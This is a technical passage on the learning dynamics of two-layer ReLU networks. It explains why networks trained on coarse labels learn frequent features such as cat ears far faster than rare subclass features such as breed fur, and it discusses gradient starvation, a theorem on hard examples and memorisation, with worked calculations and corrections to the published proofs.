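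By the same induction, a neuron that starts below the lower limit for Persian fur remains silent on it throughout training, even if it grows strongly because of another feature. The network can therefore get better at recognising Persian fur only by strengthening the few neurons that responded to it from the beginning.

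## How the weights grow along class features, and why growth stops

Before training, the network has about as many neurons that detect cat ears as neurons that detect Persian fur, and the two groups are about equally strong. By the end of training, the network responds about k times more strongly to ears than to the fur of any one breed. Hong and colleagues prove this in two phases. In the first phase, all scores are close to zero and every example affects the weights equally. In the second, the network classifies its training examples with growing confidence, and their effect on the weights fades.

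### Growth at a constant rate

The first phase lasts until some training example's score for one of the classes reaches 1/d. Until then, the factor $1-q_y$ in the gradient step (the error factor) stays within about 1/d of one half for every example.

Consider an ear detector among the cat neurons. It is active only on patches with cat ears, so dog pictures drop out of its update. A batch of N examples contains N/2 cats with about $s^*$ ear patches each, or $Ns^*/2$ ear patches in total. Each of them contributes half of $v_+$, plus some noise. Multiplying the sum by $\eta/(NP)$, the prefactor in the gradient step, gives

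$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{NP}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{Ns^*}{2}\,v_+ = \frac{\eta s^*}{4P}\,v_+ .$$

For a detector of Persian fur, only the N/(2k) Persians in the batch count. The same calculation gives a step of $\eta s^*/(4kP)$ along the fur direction, k times less. With P = 1,000 patches, $s^*$ = 20 and k = 100 breeds, an ear detector gains 0.005η per step and a fur detector 0.00005η. (These values are chosen for illustration and are too small for the theorem.)

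All detectors of one feature are active on the same patches, so they receive identical updates at every step. One number per feature is therefore enough to track the group's growth.

The noise in the ear patches also enters the update, but it points in a different random direction in each patch. The sum of n such vectors has a length proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, while the feature parts add up in proportion to n. The ratio of noise to feature is therefore smaller in an ear detector's update than in a single patch, by a factor of $\sqrt{Ns^*/2}$. For a fur detector, which sees fewer patches, the factor is $\sqrt{Ns^*/(2k)}$. With N = 20,000, the two factors are about 447 and 45. The theorem requires N to exceed kd by some power of log d, which makes the averaging even stronger. The noise keeps averaging out from step to step because every batch has new noise. On a fixed training set, the same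 noise vectors recur and can add up, which is how memorisation begins.

The ratio of 1/k applies to the growth, not to the initial weights. One lemma in the appendix says that the overlaps themselves have a ratio of order 1/k at every step from the first. This can't be right at the start, when the overlaps are about equal. It becomes true once the growth far outweighs the initial values. Suppose that η equals $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation of the initial weights, and that d = 1,000, so that detectors start with an overlap of at least 5.4$\sigma_0$. An ear detector at this lower limit doubles its overlap in about 1,100 steps, and a fur detector in about 110,000. Under the theorem's conditions, the ratio settles well before the first phase ends, so the slip does no harm. (Neither calculation is in the paper.)

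### Growth like a logarithm

Let F be the score for "cat" on a typical cat picture. The dog neurons hardly respond to cat features, so F is also the lead of the correct class, and the error factor is $1/(1+e^F)$. Let a be the amount by which each ear detector's overlap has grown, and b the same for each detector of the picture's breed of fur. If every feature has M detectors, the score is

$$F = s^* M\,(a+b).$$

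This leaves out the threshold, which cancels only a fraction $1/\log^5 d$ of the growth, and the tiny initial responses. In each step, a and b grow by

$$\Delta a = \frac{\eta s^*}{2P}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^F}, \qquad \Delta b = \frac{1}{k}\,\Delta a .$$

At F = 0 these are the steps of the first phase. Adding them up gives the change in the score:

$$\Delta F = \frac{C}{1+e^F}, \qquad C = \Bigl(1+\frac1k\Bigr)\frac{M\eta s^{*2}}{2P}.$$

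The steps are small, so time can stand in for the number of steps t, and the equation becomes $(1+e^F)\,dF = C\,dt$. Its solution with F = 0 at the start is

$$F + e^F = 1 + Ct .$$

This formula, which is not in the paper, covers both phases. While F is small, $e^F$ is about 1 + F, so the score grows in proportion to time, as Ct/2. Once F is large, $e^F$ makes up most of the left side and the score is about log(Ct). Each step then adds about 1/t, so the score grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which increases without limit but more and more slowly.

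Hong and colleagues prove the logarithmic law for the period after every training example's error factor has fallen to the order of $1/\log^5 d$. Their error term is at most of order $1/\log^3 d$ over any polynomial number of steps. But the constant they give, $\eta s^*/(2kP)$, doesn't follow from their update rule. It is the coefficient for a single fur detector's overlap, whereas the score sums M detectors over $s^*$ patches and also includes the ears. The constant derived here is larger by a factor of $(k+1)Ms^*$. With k = 100, $s^*$ = 20 and M = 5, this factor is 10,100, so the paper's constant would make training appear about 10,000 times slower. The theorem still holds, because the factor is at most polynomial in d and so changes the logarithm by at most the order of log d.

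The error factor multiplies both Δa and Δb, so as it shrinks, growth along the ears and fur features slows by the same proportion, and fur never catches up. In the simplified equations, growth along fur stays at exactly 1/k of growth along ears. Hong and colleagues prove that the ratio is Θ(1/k), meaning 1/k up to a constant factor.

The theorem covers at most a polynomial number of steps, so the score on a training example is at most of order $\log d$. The fur's contribution to that score is therefore at most of order $(\log d)/k$, which tends to zero as $d$ grows because $k$ must be at least $s^*\log^5 d$.

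In the main text, the response to a single ear patch reaches order log d, but in the appendix this is the order of the total over all ear patches. The response to a single patch should therefore be about $s^*$ times smaller. The upper bound on the response to fur still holds and is looser than necessary.

### The shares of ears and fur

The table uses the formula with k = 100. The first column gives the time as Ct, so the other columns don't depend on the learning rate or the number of detectors.

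| Ct | Cat score F | Error factor | Part from ears | Part from fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.049 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 2.16 | 0.022 |
| 103 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 4.55 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 6.83 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.00010 | 9.12 | 0.091 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0000010 | 13.7 | 0.14 |

At a score of 4.60, the network gives the correct class a probability of 99 per cent, and the loss is about 0.01. Ears supply 4.55 of the score and fur supplies 0.046. With P = 1,000, $s^*$ = 20, M = 5 and a learning rate of 0.01, reaching this score takes about 10,200 steps. Training for nearly 100 times as long reduces the loss to 0.0001 but only doubles the fur's part, to 0.091. For fur to supply 4.60, the total score would have to reach 464.6, and Ct would have to be about $6\times10^{201}$.

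The table assumes that every cat has exactly 20 ear patches, but the number varies. Cats with few ear patches have lower scores, so they keep larger error factors and contribute more of the gradient late in training. At a score of 4.6, a rough calculation gives fur about 1.25/k of the growth of ears, instead of 1/k. The effect disappears for the very large values of $s^*$ that the theorem requires.

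Rarity determines how much more slowly fur grows than ears, while saturation limits how much they grow in total. With the constant-slope loss that Yu and colleagues used in 2019, the error factor effectively stays at one half forever. Fur would still grow 100 times more slowly than ears, but its contribution would reach 4.60 at Ct = 929, so the network would learn fur late instead of practically never.

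Longer training also fails to improve the ratio for a reason that has nothing to do with speed. Many combinations of a and b give every cat the same score. The combination with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, has b = a/k, because strengthening the ear detectors raises the scores of all k breeds at once, while strengthening one breed's fur detectors raises only that breed's score. Gradient descent reaches the same combination. A penalty on large weights would therefore not be expected to help fur in this model. (This calculation, too, is not in the paper.)

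### Gradient starvation

The idea that a frequent feature can stop a rare one from being learned is older than the cat-and-dog model. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named it gradient starvation. In their model, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction λ of the examples also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfectly informative. Training stops as soon as the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. They prove that an input with only the rarer feature then gets a probability of at most

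$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}} .$$

The logarithm in the exponent is the score that corresponds to a probability of 1 − δ, and the rarer feature can produce at most λ times that score. If λ = 0.1 and training stops at a probability of 99 per cent, the bound is 61 per cent. Training to 99.99 per cent raises it only to 72 per cent. If λ = 0.01 and training stops at 99 per cent, the bound is 51 per cent, barely better than guessing. This matches the table above, where fur's score of 0.046 corresponds to a probability of 51 per cent.

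The 2018 proof makes stronger assumptions about the starting point. Its neurons already separate the two classes before training, and in the main version each neuron's initial alignment with the frequent feature is at least 1/λ times its alignment with the rare one. Part of the imbalance therefore exists before training, although an appendix relaxes some of the assumptions. Hong and colleagues start both features off equally, so their result is better evidence that training itself creates the imbalance.

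Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They made the dog pictures brighter and the cat pictures darker, then trained a standard deep network on them. The network classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered ones, which is worse than chance. It had evidently relied on brightness and learned little else of use. The researchers attribute this to frequency, because whiskers and face shapes appear in fewer pictures than the brightness cue. But brightness was also a very strong and simple cue, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from frequency.

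Fur is learned slowly both because it is rare and because ears reduce the error that drives its learning. We can separate these effects by applying the equations above to training pictures without ears. At Ct = 103, with C still the constant for training with ears, fur would contribute 0.45 to the score instead of 0.046. After 100 times as long, it would contribute 4.6 instead of 0.09. The difference is already tenfold at the earlier time, and it widens because, without ears, the error factor of the Persians stays high until the network has learned their fur. Most of the fur's weakness late in training is therefore due to ears rather than rarity.

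*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this comparison into a definition. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength whenever they are coupled, which roughly means that they occur in the same examples. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of the weights. In such networks, the features are fixed at the start, and training only changes how much the network uses each one. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the approach unsuitable for their question of what the neurons learn to detect.

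The 2020 paper also trained a network of 500 hidden neurons on points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them by the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Training longer, penalizing large weights, or using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, didn't restore the curve. Every point had both coordinates, so rarity cannot explain why the network ignored the vertical one. The result supports the part of the argument about saturation, which is that little gradient is left for other features once one feature is enough for confident answers.

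Saturation also occurs with the hinge loss, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analysed. Its gradient keeps its full strength until the score reaches 1 and then vanishes. In the cat example, training with this loss would end with ears contributing 100/101 of the score and fur 1/101 (again a calculation not in the papers). These shares are the same as with cross-entropy, but growth stops abruptly instead of gradually.

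*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the influence of one training example on the network's answer to another as a force. The force comes from the gap between the network's prediction on the first example and that example's label, and how much of it reaches the second example depends partly on how similar the two are. For two classes, the size of the gap is proportional to the error factor. An easy Persian could in principle improve the network's answer to a close-up of Persian fur, because they share a feature. But by the time the network has learned ears, the easy Persian exerts almost no force.

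### When a lead compounds

An active ReLU neuron adds the same patches to its weights whether its response is large or small. The weights therefore grow linearly in the first phase, and a feature that appears half as often ends up with half the response. Other activation functions behave differently.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, raise the output of the ReLU to a power q greater than 2. Their inputs have two patches, one with a signal that indicates the class and one with noise. The derivative of $z^q$ is $qz^{q-1}$, so the update along the signal is larger for neurons that already respond to it more strongly. For q = 3 and a constant error factor, the overlap w of a neuron with a feature follows

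$$w' = a w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{w_0}{1 - a w_0 t},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial overlap and a is now a constant that sets the speed. The solution becomes infinite at $t = 1/(aw_0)$. At that moment, a second feature with the same initial overlap but half the speed has reached only $w_0/(1-\tfrac12) = 2w_0$. With one hundredth of the speed, like the fur of one breed among 100, it has grown by 1 per cent.

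In actual training, saturation keeps growth finite. But if every example contains the faster feature, saturation slows both features by about the same factor, so the feature with half the speed never exceeds twice its initial overlap, however long training lasts. In the ReLU network, by contrast, fur keeps a fixed share of a slowly growing score.

Compounding also magnifies chance differences in the starting overlaps. If two features have the same speed but one starts with overlap $w_0$ and the other with $0.9w_0$, the second has reached only $9w_0$ when the first becomes infinite. In the ReLU network, the initial difference stays the same size and soon becomes negligible relative to the growing overlaps.

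The analysis by Cao and colleagues has two stages, similar to those in the cat-and-dog proof. In the first, the slope of the loss stays roughly constant while either the signal or the noise comes to dominate. In the second, the slope shrinks and the difference in scale persists. The components of the weights along the signal and the noise never exceed four times the logarithm of the longest training time considered. For q = 3, the bound on the length of the first stage is inversely proportional to the size of the initial weights, as the formula above suggests. In the ReLU network, by contrast, the time needed to reach a given score hardly depends on the initial weights if they are small.

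The network is thus more likely to learn fur with a plain ReLU than with a higher power. Fixing the second-layer weights at 1 has a similar effect. If each neuron had its own trainable second-layer weight, starting as small as its overlap, the two would reinforce each other and grow exponentially. By the time an ear detector had grown a millionfold, a fur detector with one hundredth of the growth rate would have grown by about 15 per cent (a calculation from these assumptions, not a result in the papers). The result by Hong and colleagues therefore does not depend on a network that exaggerates small leads.

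### Trading frequency against strength

In the cat-and-dog model all features are equally strong, so frequency alone determines speed. Nguyen and colleagues let both vary. Their strong feature has strength $\beta_e$ and occurs in a fraction α of the examples, while their weak feature has strength $\beta_d$ and occurs in all of them. They prove that gradient descent learns the strong feature first if

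$$\alpha^{1/3}\beta_e > \beta_d .$$

The condition compares the early learning speeds of the two features, which are proportional to frequency times the cube of strength in this network. One factor of strength comes from the patch and the other two from the derivative of the cubic activation. A feature twice as strong as its rival is therefore learned first even if it occurs in only slightly more than an eighth of the examples.

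Both overlaps grow by compounding, so the theorem gives a sharp separation. By the time some neuron has learned the strong feature, no neuron's overlap with the weak feature has risen above the order of its initial size, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers only this early period. Afterwards, the examples without the strong feature still have large error factors and continue to drive the learning of the weak one. The cat-and-dog model has no such examples, because every training picture shows ears.

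In a ReLU network, strength counts for less. It enters once when a patch adds to the weights and once more when the neuron responds to a patch, so the response to a feature grows in proportion to its frequency times the square of its strength. For a given number of detectors, fur that occurs in one cat in 100 would have to be 10 times as strong as ears to produce an equal response. With the cubic activation, a strength of about 4.6 times that of ears would be enough for it to grow as fast. (Both figures are calculated from the update rules.)

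## Why easy test examples are classified correctly and hard ones are not

In the worked example with 100 breeds, an easy cat scores 4.60, with 4.55 from its ears and 0.046 from its fur. A hard cat has the fur but no ears, and also contains a little material that favours "dog". The network's answer depends on whether the fur's 0.046 is larger than the network's response to that material.

### The theorem in full

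Hong and colleagues' theorem on coarse labels (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024) requires the number of breeds k to be at least a certain power of log d. If this and the other conditions on the data and the network hold, then with high probability there is a step $T^*$, at most polynomial in d, for which three statements are true. Here y is an example's correct class and y′ is the other class.

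1. From step $T^*$ on, for up to poly(d) steps, the loss on every example in the current training batch is o(1).
2. During the same period, a new easy example satisfies
$$\mathbb{P}\bigl[F_y(X_{\text{easy}}) \le F_{y'}(X_{\text{easy}})\bigr] \le o(1).$$
3. At every step from 0 to poly(d), a new hard example satisfies
$$\mathbb{P}\bigl[F_y(X_{\text{hard}}) \le F_{y'}(X_{\text{hard}})\bigr] \ge \Omega(1).$$

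The inequality signs mean that a tie counts as a mistake.

In the theorem, "with high probability" refers to the randomness in the training run, and the probabilities inside the statements refer to the randomness in the new example, including its breed, the number and positions of its feature patches, its noise and any distractors. So nearly every training run produces a network that gets almost all easy examples right and a fixed share of hard examples wrong. This is a stronger result than if a fixed share of training runs failed on hard examples and the rest succeeded.

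Statement 1 nearly implies statement 2, because each batch is a fresh draw of easy examples that the network has not seen before, and a loss below 0.69 on an example means the network classifies it correctly. Statement 3 is more surprising because it covers the whole of training, so no stopping time within the theorem's range gives a network that classifies hard examples reliably.

### An easy cat

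The number of ear patches in an easy cat is random, but for large $s^*$ it rarely strays far from $s^*$. Hong and colleagues use the range from $s^*(1-s^{*-1/3})$ to $s^*(1+s^{*-1/3})$. For $s^*$ = 1,000 this is 900 to 1,100, and about 0.2 per cent of pictures fall outside it. For $s^*$ = 20 it is roughly 13 to 27, and about 9 per cent fall outside. (These percentages are not in the paper.)

The ear detectors among the cat neurons are active on all of these patches. If there are M detectors per feature, and each has grown by a in the direction of its ears, the cat score is at least about

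$$F_+ \ge \bigl(1-s^{*-1/3}\bigr)\, s^* M a ,$$

which exceeds some positive constant from step $T^*$ on. The fur adds a little more.

A few dog neurons respond to cat ears or Persian fur, but never more strongly than they did before training. Their total contribution to the dog score is at most of order $s^* d^{c_0}\sigma_0$. With the largest initial weights the theorem allows, this bound is of order $d^{c_0-3}/\log d$, or about $3\times10^{-10}$ for d = 1,000 with all constants set to 1.

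The remaining patches contain only noise, and the thresholds keep every neuron from activating on them. The cat score is therefore at least a constant, and the dog score is practically zero. This margin is wide enough that even a cat image that happens to have only one ear patch would be classified correctly.

The network also gets easy examples right long before step $T^*$. In the earlier example with P = 1,000, $s^*$ = 20 and a learning rate equal to $\sigma_0$, a cat-ear detector among the cat neurons gains 0.005$\sigma_0$ per step, and one among the dog neurons loses the same amount. For d = 1,000, no overlap is likely to start more than 2.9$\sigma_0$ above the threshold, so after about 600 steps the dog neurons no longer respond to cat ears at all. At that point the scores are still tiny and the loss is still 0.69. With five detectors per feature and the largest permitted $\sigma_0$,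 reducing the loss to 0.01 would take about 14 trillion steps. (Both step counts are calculated from the update rule and are not in the paper.)

### The same task for a linear classifier

Without thresholds, even a linear classifier that knew the features perfectly would fail on easy examples if they had enough noise patches. How well it does also depends on how much weight it gives to fur. Suppose it gives weight 1 to the ears of each class and weight w to the fur of each breed. For an easy cat, the lead of "cat" over "dog" averages $s^*(1+w)$, and its standard deviation due to noise is

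$$\sigma_\zeta\sqrt{2P(1+kw^2)} ,$$

where $\sigma_\zeta$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each direction. The two ear directions and the 2k fur directions each pick up noise from all P patches.

If $s^*$ = 20, $\sigma_\zeta$ = 0.02 and w = 0 (so that the classifier uses only ears), the classifier is wrong on about 41 per cent of inputs with 10 million patches and on almost none with 1,000.

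The formula also shows which fur weight would suit a linear classifier best. The ratio of the lead to its standard deviation is greatest at w = 1/k, because every fur direction picks up noise in all pictures but signal in only one cat in k. With 100 breeds, giving fur the same weight as ears would cut the ratio to a fifth of what ears alone achieve. The trained ReLU network ends up with the same proportion of 1/k, but for it a stronger response to fur would cost nothing on easy examples, since its fur neurons ignore noise. (These calculations, too, are not in the paper.)

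### Fur against weak dog ears

A hard Persian has about $s^*$ patches of Persian fur at full strength, and on average $s^\dagger$ patches with a weak copy of dog ears. Let $\alpha^\dagger$ be the strength of these copies. The cat neurons' fur detectors have grown by about a/k each, and the dog neurons' ear detectors by about a, because the two classes are mirror images of each other. Leaving the large noise patch aside for now, the scores are

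$$F_+ \approx \frac{s^*}{k}\,Ma, \qquad F_- \approx s^\dagger\alpha^\dagger Ma .$$

The network therefore answers "dog" if

$$s^\dagger\alpha^\dagger > \frac{s^*}{k} .$$

The growth a has dropped out. More training raises both scores in the same proportion and leaves the answer unchanged.

With $s^*$ = 20 and k = 100, the right-hand side is 0.2, so one dog-ear patch of strength 0.2 cancels the evidence from 20 patches of fur. The table shows the result for several hard Persians at the point in training where an easy cat scores 4.60 and one full-strength ear patch changes the score by 0.23.

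| Weak dog ears in the picture | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0 | 51.1% |
| One patch of strength 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 50.6% |
| One patch of strength 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 50.0% |
| One patch of strength 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.114 | 48.3% |
| Three patches of strength 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.137 | 47.7% |

The theorem's conditions guarantee that the evidence from the weak dog ears outweighs the cat evidence. They require at least $s^*\log^5 d$ breeds, so $s^*/k$ is at most $1/\log^5 d$. They also require the strength $\alpha^\dagger$ to be at least $1/\log^4 d$ and $s^\dagger$ to be at least 1. The dog evidence is therefore at least $\log d$ times as large as the cat evidence. At $d = 10^{122}$, roughly the smallest dimension at which the conditions can all hold, this factor is about 280.

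The minimum strength also ensures that weak ears exceed the neurons' thresholds. The rise in these thresholds removes at most a fraction $1/\log d$ of the response. The initial threshold matters only at the very beginning, because once a dog-ear detector has grown by $\sigma_0\log^5 d$, even the weakest permitted dog ear activates it.

One step of the published proof needs a repair. When Hong and colleagues compare the two scores late in training, their inequality omits the factor $\alpha^\dagger$, which they include a few lines earlier, and so counts each faint dog ear at full strength. Restoring the factor reduces the guaranteed margin to a factor of log d. Their proof also allows the growth of the two classes' ear detectors to differ by a factor of order log d, which could cancel the entire margin. The conclusion still holds, because both classes' scores follow the same logarithm of time,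 so their ear detectors can't differ that much.

The mistakes are hesitant ones, as the last column of the table suggests. In the theorem's range, the total strength of the weak copies is at most of order 1/log d, while the response to one full-strength ear patch is at most of order $(\log d)/s^*$. The dog score of a hard cat is then at most of order $1/s^*$, which tends to zero, and the probability of "cat" tends to one half. A system that declined to answer in such cases would avoid these mistakes. (This conclusion is not in the paper, whose theorem covers only which score is higher.)

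### What the large noise patch does

At the start of training, the weak dog ears have no effect because no detector has grown enough to respond to them. The theorem still covers these early steps, for which the proof relies on the patch of unusually large noise.

Suppose d is one million and the noise in this patch has a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. The noise vector then has a length of about 50, and its initial inner product with a neuron typically has a magnitude of about 50$\sigma_0$. The threshold is only 7.6$\sigma_0$, so about 44 per cent of all neurons are active on the patch. With $1.6\times10^{13}$ neurons per class, the cat neurons and the dog neurons produce nearly the same total, but the difference is typically about 150 million times $\sigma_0$, whereas a fur detector's initial response to a fur patch is at most about 4$\sigma_0$. The network's answer therefore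 depends on the noise, and it is "dog" for about half of the pictures.

Hong and colleagues compare the total response to the noise with the response to features, whereas the relevant quantity is the difference between the two classes' totals. This difference is much smaller than either total, but it still exceeds the initial response to features by roughly a factor of d, so their conclusion is correct. (The figures for d = 1,000,000 are worked out from the paper's settings.)

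The influence of the noise patch does not grow with training. Most neurons never change, so their response to the patch stays the same. The few neurons that learn a feature can't respond more strongly to the noise, because their thresholds rise faster than their inner products with it. Meanwhile, the dog-ear detectors keep growing. By the time any training score reaches 1/d, at the end of the first phase, the response to weak dog ears is much larger than the difference caused by the noise.

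The proof first shows that weak dog ears outweigh fur for the rest of training, then uses the noise patch again to conclude that the network answers "dog" with constant probability. This is enough for the theorem but understates the effect, because late in training a single weak dog ear makes the network wrong whichever class the noise pushes towards.

The exceptions are hard examples that happen to contain no weak dog ear. In the data model, the number of weak copies is random with mean $s^\dagger$, but the proof fixes it at $s^\dagger$. The chance of having none is about $e^{-s^\dagger}$. For $s^\dagger = 1$, about 37 per cent of hard cats contain no dog ears, and a well-trained network classifies these correctly and the other 63 per cent wrongly. For $s^\dagger = 3$, the error rate is 95 per cent. These estimates follow from the theorem's conditions but do not appear in the paper. They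 imply that the error rate on hard examples rises from about one half at the start of training to 63 per cent or more at the end.

### Removing the distractors

A clean close-up of Persian fur contains neither weak dog ears nor the large noise patch. Hong and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the bounds in the proof are enough to work out what the network does with it.

Before training, the cat neurons and the dog neurons include about equally many detectors of Persian fur, so the network is as likely to label the close-up wrongly as correctly. With the same figures as for ears, each step strengthens the detectors among the cat neurons by 0.00005$\sigma_0$ and weakens those among the dog neurons by the same amount. After at most about 59,000 steps, no dog neuron responds to Persian fur. The cat neurons still do, so the network labels the close-up correctly from then on. This takes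 100 times as long as for an easy cat but is still very early in training, when the loss has hardly changed.

In the next table, we apply the same reasoning to each of the two kinds of distractor. The error rates before training are averages over many breeds and training runs.

| What the picture contains besides fur and ordinary noise | Error rate before training | Error rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
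| Nothing | about 50% | near 0 |
| The large noise patch only | about 50% | near 0 |
| At least one weak dog ear, with or without the large noise patch | about 50% | near 100% |

The lasting failure is thus due entirely to the weak dog ears. On a clean close-up, the network's response to fur is small, but it is enough for a correct classification because it is far larger than anything the dog neurons produce. The main text of the paper instead argues that the network "almost cannot detect subclass features" and therefore can't classify examples that depend on them. The proof in the appendix avoids this mistake because it uses the distractors.

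Still, a small error can reverse a lead of 0.046. If features missing from the model, such as the background or the lighting, added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the lead, the network would classify only about 54 per cent of clean close-ups correctly, but still practically all easy cats. Weak dog ears are a mathematically convenient example of interference, and many other kinds would have a similar effect.

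### Objections to the set-up

The theorem depends on how Hong and colleagues set up the problem, and a critic could say that their definition of a hard example guarantees the result. They remove the feature that the network has learned, add a trace of the corresponding feature of the other class, and set the minimum number of breeds high enough for the trace to decide the classification. The made-up hard Persian shown patch by patch earlier had only two breeds per class. If the fur neurons in that example had half the weights and thresholds of the ear neurons, as training with two breeds would produce, the cat score would be 0.91 and the dog score 0.35, so the network would classify the image correctly. Ignoring the noise in the additional fur directions, it would take six breeds per class to make the network wrong.

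Hong and colleagues call their lower bound on the number of breeds mild, and it does grow more slowly than any power of d, but it exceeds $\log^{20} d$, which for d = 1,000 is about $6\times10^{16}$ breeds. The inequality $s^\dagger\alpha^\dagger > s^*/k$ is a better guide to when the effect should occur, since it can hold with a few breeds if the misleading features are strong enough. Hong and colleagues answer the more general complaint that their setting is restrictive by saying that it matches those of earlier analyses, including Cao and colleagues' and Allen-Zhu and Li's, and that the available mathematical tools make such restrictions necessary.

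A network can still classify hard examples correctly under this definition. If it responded to fur as strongly as to ears, 20 patches of fur would outweigh a dog ear of strength 0.2 by a factor of 100. Hong and colleagues also prove that the same kind of network, trained on the same easy pictures with breed labels, classifies hard examples correctly with probability 1 − o(1). The definition ensures that a network with weak fur detectors will fail, but we still need to prove that training with coarse labels leaves them weak.

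One can also fairly object that the theorem tests the network on hard examples, which were absent from its training data. The introduction to the 2024 paper assumes that training and test inputs have nearly the same distribution, which is compatible with the theorem only if hard examples are also rare in the test data. But the network was trained on the fur, since every batch contains many Persians. A hard example differs from those Persians in having the fur without the ears.

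Hong and colleagues reply that most examples in any dataset should be easy, and that a few hard training examples might not help in practice. Real datasets are finite and flawed, and a network could overfit to them before it learned the rare features, which it learns more slowly and from noisier updates. In a footnote to the 2023 version, they say that allowing a small portion of hard examples would give a "perturbed" version of the results. They prove neither the overfitting claim nor the footnote's claim, and leave the matter to future work. The footnote's claim is more doubtful, because a hard training example that the network gets wrong keeps a large error factor and continues to change the weights long after the easy examples have stopped.

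The constant in Ω(1) could be very small. An error rate that stayed at one in a million as d grew would satisfy the theorem. The paper gives no value for the constant and says only that the noise "clearly" favours the wrong class with constant probability. By the estimates above, the error rate is about one half early in training and 63 per cent or more later, so the constant is large in this model.

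Even so, a high error rate on hard examples can have little effect on a network's overall accuracy. If 2 per cent of the pictures in a test set were hard and the network got 63 per cent of those wrong, they would add only 1.3 percentage points to its error rate. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the problem, and would have to score the hard pictures separately to detect it.

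## Memorisation when hard examples are in the training set

If a network fails on hard pictures, adding some to its training set may not fix the problem. The network can learn to answer "cat" for a particular close-up of Persian fur without learning anything about fur, because every photograph has accidental details of its own that the network can use instead.

### Fitting an example through its own noise

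Suppose a cat neuron is active on a noise patch ξ of a training picture. The gradient step adds a small multiple of ξ to the neuron's weights, which raises its response to this patch in proportion to $\|\xi\|^2$. Its response to another picture's noise patch ξ′ changes in proportion to $\langle \xi, \xi' \rangle$, which is positive or negative by chance and typically smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. If d = 10,000, the effect on the other picture is about 1 per cent as large. If every step uses the same training picture, that picture's score keeps rising while the scores of new pictures hardly improve. This growth of the weights along one training example's own noise is called memorisation.

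Overfitting is a broader term than memorisation, and usually means that a network does much better on its training examples than on new ones. A network that memorises can still do well on new examples if it has also learned the class features, and a network can do badly on new examples without having memorised anything. For example, if many training pictures show dogs on beds, the network may learn beds as a dog feature and fail on dogs photographed outdoors.

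Memorisation is hard to distinguish from learning a rare feature. If a training set contains only one picture of a Persian cat, the network might fit it through its fur patches or through its noise. Fitting the fur patches strengthens a direction that all Persians share, whereas fitting the noise doesn't help the network classify other Persians. In both cases, the network might misclassify the picture if trained without it, so a memorisation score that compares training with and without the picture can't separate the two.

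This ambiguity affects a well-known argument for memorisation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes Feldman's 2020 proof that a classifier must fit the labels of rare examples to come close to the lowest possible error. The learner cannot reliably tell a genuine rare example from an outlier, so it does best to fit both, unless too many labels are wrong. The argument does not determine which part of the picture the network uses to fit the labels.

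Fitting a rare example can teach a model the rare feature. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports an experiment with a linear model, 1,000 training examples and 10,000 possible features. Each rare feature occurred at most about ten times, and many occurred only once. The model fitted the training data almost perfectly. Its error on the rare features was roughly proportional to the noise level in most settings, and a single example was enough to learn a rare feature when there was little noise.

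### A few hard examples in the cat-and-dog model

The theorem on coarse labels proves nothing about memorisation, because no noise vector ever returns in its training batches. The settings of Hong and colleagues nevertheless allow a rough check of their remark that a network might overfit a few hard training examples before it learns the rare features. (None of the following figures are in the paper.)

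The network would memorise little from easy examples even if training reused the same ones at every step. The thresholds keep all neurons inactive on ordinary noise patches, so gradient updates never add these patches to the weights. The updates do add the noise within a feature patch, but its squared length is only about $1/\log^{20} d$, compared with 1 for the feature.

A hard example also has a patch of unusually large noise, such as glare. In the earlier example with d = 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about 44 per cent of neurons are active on this patch, or $1.4\times10^{13}$ across both classes. Each step raises the active cat neurons' responses to the glare and lowers those of the active dog neurons, both in proportion to the glare's squared length of 2,500. The glare therefore increases the picture's lead in proportion to $1.4\times10^{13}\times 2{,}500 = 3.5\times10^{16}$.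 With five fur detectors and 20 fur patches, one Persian contributes only $5\times20\times20 = 2{,}000$ through fur.

All Persians in the training set contribute to the same fur direction, but the set would need about 18 trillion of them for fur to add as much to this picture's lead as the picture's own glare does. Most of this imbalance comes from the theorem's enormous number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons per class and still five fur detectors, about 1,100 Persians would be enough.

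Once the network has fitted the picture by memorising its glare, the error factor falls towards zero and the picture stops strengthening the fur detectors. A new hard Persian has different glare, so the memorised weights affect it only about a thousandth as much. This makes the remark by Hong and colleagues plausible in their own model, at least for hard examples that contain the large noise patch. The network can't memorise a clean close-up this way, because its ordinary noise activates no neurons.

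### When the learned view is missing

Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2020 that this kind of memorisation occurs in their multi-view model. In their introductory example, a network that has learned one feature per class, such as headlights for cars, can classify 90 per cent of the training pictures, including half of the single-view ones.

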